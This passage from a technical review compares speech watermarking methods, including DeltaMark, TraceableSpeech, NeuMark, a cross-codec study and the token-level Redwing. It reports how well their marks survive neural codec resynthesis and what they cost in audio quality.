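Durability again came with a lower PESQ, seemingly because training for it had changed the encoder and decoder themselves. The added change, $\Delta$, was not the direct cause. When Hu and colleagues left it out at synthesis, PESQ barely moved in the balanced version, from 3.727 to 3.734, and fell in the focused version, from 3.51 to 3.43. The durability was also narrow, since accuracy was close to chance when they resampled the speech to 16,000 samples per second before applying EnCodec.

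Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026), in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, examined why such marks survive. Their system, DeltaMark, adds a pattern $d$ to EnCodec's latents. After decoding the speech and encoding it again, they compared the latents with those of unmarked speech to find the remaining pattern $d'$, and calculated

$$\frac{d'\cdot d}{\|d\|^2}$$

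After EnCodec rebuilt the speech at 24 kilobits per second, the share of the original pattern that survived in its own direction was 0.46 for trained patterns and 0.24 for random ones of equal size. A codec removes much of a random change but keeps changes that resemble the features it uses to rebuild speech. Brulec and colleagues found much of this advantage even without codecs in training. After another codec, TiCodec, DeltaMark's detector found only 6.9% of the marked clips.

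Much of the quality loss in DeltaMark's speech came from the codec that carries the mark. The marked speech scored 3.32 on PESQ against the original, but EnCodec's unmarked speech, without rounding, scored only 3.89. Against this unmarked version, the marked speech scored 3.73.

### Systems without a Mel-spectrogram

*TraceableSpeech* (Zhou, Yi and colleagues, 2024) generates speech without a Mel-spectrogram. A language model based on VALL-E predicts neural codec tokens from text, and the system converts these into features. It merges the same encoded message with every frame before the decoder turns the features into a waveform, so the extractor can still read the message after someone cuts out part of the clip.

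With a 16-bit message, marked speech from the codec scored 3.57 on PESQ against the recordings, compared with 3.20 for another codec's speech marked by WavMark. On speech generated from text, the extractor recovered 99% of the message. It still recovered over 99% after two random cuts, while WavMark's accuracy fell to 77%. A version with a 24-bit message reached 95.6% on 0.3-second clips. Zhou and colleagues did not test re-synthesis.

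TraceableSpeech avoids part of the dilemma because its decoder doesn't have to follow a Mel-spectrogram, so the message can enter features that also describe finer detail. But if a second vocoder rebuilds the speech from a Mel-spectrogram, only information in the Mel values can survive, however the first system made the speech. TraceableSpeech has some protection against this loss because its extractor reads a Mel-spectrogram, so training must put the mark in the Mel values.

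If a second codec uses 1,000 bits per second, the speech and the mark must both fit into those bits. Wu, Huang and Toda (2026), in *NeuMark*, retrained TraceableSpeech with EnCodec among the distortions and tested it with 16-bit marks. Accuracy averaged 73% over six codec conditions and fell to 50% with WavTokenizer, which represents each frame by a single token. NeuMark, which marks every layer of a codec's features, averaged 87% or 91% depending on its training, but did little better than chance with WavTokenizer. The more durable version changed the speech more, with a PESQ of 3.35 against the codec's unmarked output, compared with 4.36 for the other version.

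A zero-bit mark has an easier task. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, trained the decoder of the neural codec DAC to help a detector, as in collaborative watermarking. Training still included a loss that compares Mel-spectrograms, so removing the Mel input had not removed that constraint. Without codecs among the training distortions, the detector found every marked clip in undistorted speech but fewer than 2% after any neural codec. (All these rates allow 1% false alarms.)

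Training with Mimi and SNAC, two codecs that use only about 1 kilobit per second, raised detection to about 98% after the speech passed through EnCodec or DAC, and to between 63% and 84% after four low-bitrate codecs. Twenty-six listeners compared the marked speech with recordings on a scale from −3 to 3. The average difference was −0.09 ± 0.30, so the test found no clear loss. Juvela also found that a mark trained with one codec could fail on another. A mark trained with Mimi survived Mimi in 96.7% of clips but SNAC in only 2.3%.

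*Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (Lee, Jeong and Liu, 2026) describes Redwing, a watermark that uses a secret key to make the language model slightly more likely to choose some tokens than others. The detector checks whether the pattern of tokens fits the key. Decoding and re-encoding the speech can replace a token with a similar one, so Redwing gives similar values to tokens that often replace each other. After eight passes through Mimi, the detector found the watermark in 80.7% of answers from the dialogue model Moshi, compared with 8.3% for an older method without this design.

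Redwing avoids much of the dilemma because it places its mark in the choice of sounds the model produces. The resulting differences can be large enough to survive, and listeners have no reason to notice them if the speech still sounds natural. Lee and colleagues report that Redwing reduces quality about as much as the older method does. But its mark carries no payload. A provider could give each user a separate key, but checking one clip against a hundred million keys at a 1% false-alarm rate per key would produce about a million false matches.
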